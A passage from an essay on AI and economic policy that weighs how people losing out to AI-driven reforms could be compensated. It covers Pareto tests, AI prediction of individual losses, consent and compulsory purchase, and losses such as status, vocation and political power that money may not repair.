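There are two ways around this problem. If the reform produced $150 per person instead of $100, the group could pay everybody $140 without asking about their losses. This is a good reason to take Drexler's abundance seriously, since a large enough gain could compensate everyone for the largest plausible loss. The alternative is to remove the veto. In a group of a million, an AI can be confident that the average loss is close to $80, so it could carry out the reform and give everyone $100. Half of the people would then gain $80 each and the other half would lose $40 each, so the total gain would be large,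 but the reform would fall far short of making almost everyone better off.

### An AI that already knows

Both theorems depend on people knowing things about themselves that nobody else knows. An AI that could predict each person's losses accurately would make that assumption false. It could predict that the farmer would accept $1 million, whatever she said. It could also pay the person who loses $20 a little over $20 and the person who loses $140 a little over $140, so the reform would go ahead and nobody would be worse off.

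The predictions would have to be very accurate. If the AI's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10, adding $20 to every payment still leaves about 23,000 people in a million with too little. Adding $50 would bring this below one in a million, but the reform in the example gains only $20 per person. People would also have a reason to mislead the AI. A farmer who knows that it reads her messages could exaggerate her love of the farm when she writes to her sister, in order to get a larger payment.

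Accurate predictions also allow whoever runs the AI to keep all the gains. If the AI pays each person exactly what they lose, the operator keeps $20 per person and everyone else is no better off than before. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it takes into account everyone it affects. A directly aligned AI run by a profit-seeking company would find the smallest sum each person would accept, so people who had learned to expect little would get the least. The result would pass the Pareto test, but it is hard to see how it could be fair in davidad's sense.

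It is also unclear what consent would mean. When a patient agrees to an operation, the surgeon learns what the patient wants and also receives permission. An AI that could predict the patient's answer perfectly wouldn't need the information, but it would still need permission. Suppose such an AI offers the farmer $1.1 million, and she refuses because she hopes for more. If the AI may go ahead anyway because she will be better off, she has no veto. If it must wait for her agreement, she can still block the railway by holding out, even if the AI knows she is bluffing.

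Governments already override refusals of this kind when they force owners to sell land. In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished property rules, under which nobody can take something without the owner's agreement, from liability rules, under which others can take it if they pay a price set by a court or another public body. Governments usually pay the market price. Most owners who haven't put their home up for sale value it at more than that, so compulsory purchase tends to leave them worse off. An AI that compensated each owner for their true loss would clearly improve on current practice.

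A liability rule would still change the argument for a Pareto requirement. The first premise was that everyone can accept a change that leaves them no worse off. Under a liability rule, the AI relies on its own judgment that people would accept if they were honest, instead of their actual acceptance. Many people would probably agree to this for a railway, but they might be more reluctant if the AI were deciding whether to replace their profession and they could appeal only to the same AI.

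### Losses that money may not repair

All of these schemes assume that some amount of money makes up for each loss. This is nearly true by definition for lost income, but more doubtful for lost status. In the simple case of Jackson and Kanik's model, when AI is a hundred times as productive as at the start, a 9 per cent tax keeps replaced workers at their starting income of 50. The builders, who once earned the same, now have 455 each after tax. A replaced worker who cares even slightly about relative income is therefore worse off. Higher payments could compensate someone with a mild concern for rank, but they can't restore equal rank unless the tax is high enough to make incomes equal.

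The loss of a vocation is even harder to compensate for. Korinek and Stiglitz note that jobs provide meaning as well as wages, and suggest that it may be better to subsidise jobs than to hand out money. They add that governments could support employment in services where they have a large role, such as education and healthcare. This might work well for a nurse, because many patients want a person at the bedside. It would do less for the translator of poetry, because a subsidy that paid her to go on translating couldn't make readers need her work.

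Political power may be the most serious of these losses, because compensation for the others depends on it. Workers who produce most of a country's wealth can strike, and a government funded by their taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. People who live on an annual payment have nothing comparable to withhold. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that as innovators grow richer, they may use their influence to resist redistribution, and that they may no longer have a reason to support public spending on education once machines are smart enough.

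Sanders's bill tries to give people some power as well as money. The fund would hold voting shares, and a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, could use them to block company decisions. This would give the public more power than a cheque does, though very few people would exercise it. A displaced worker who accepts full compensation is no worse off only if the payments continue, and she may have given up the means to insist on them.
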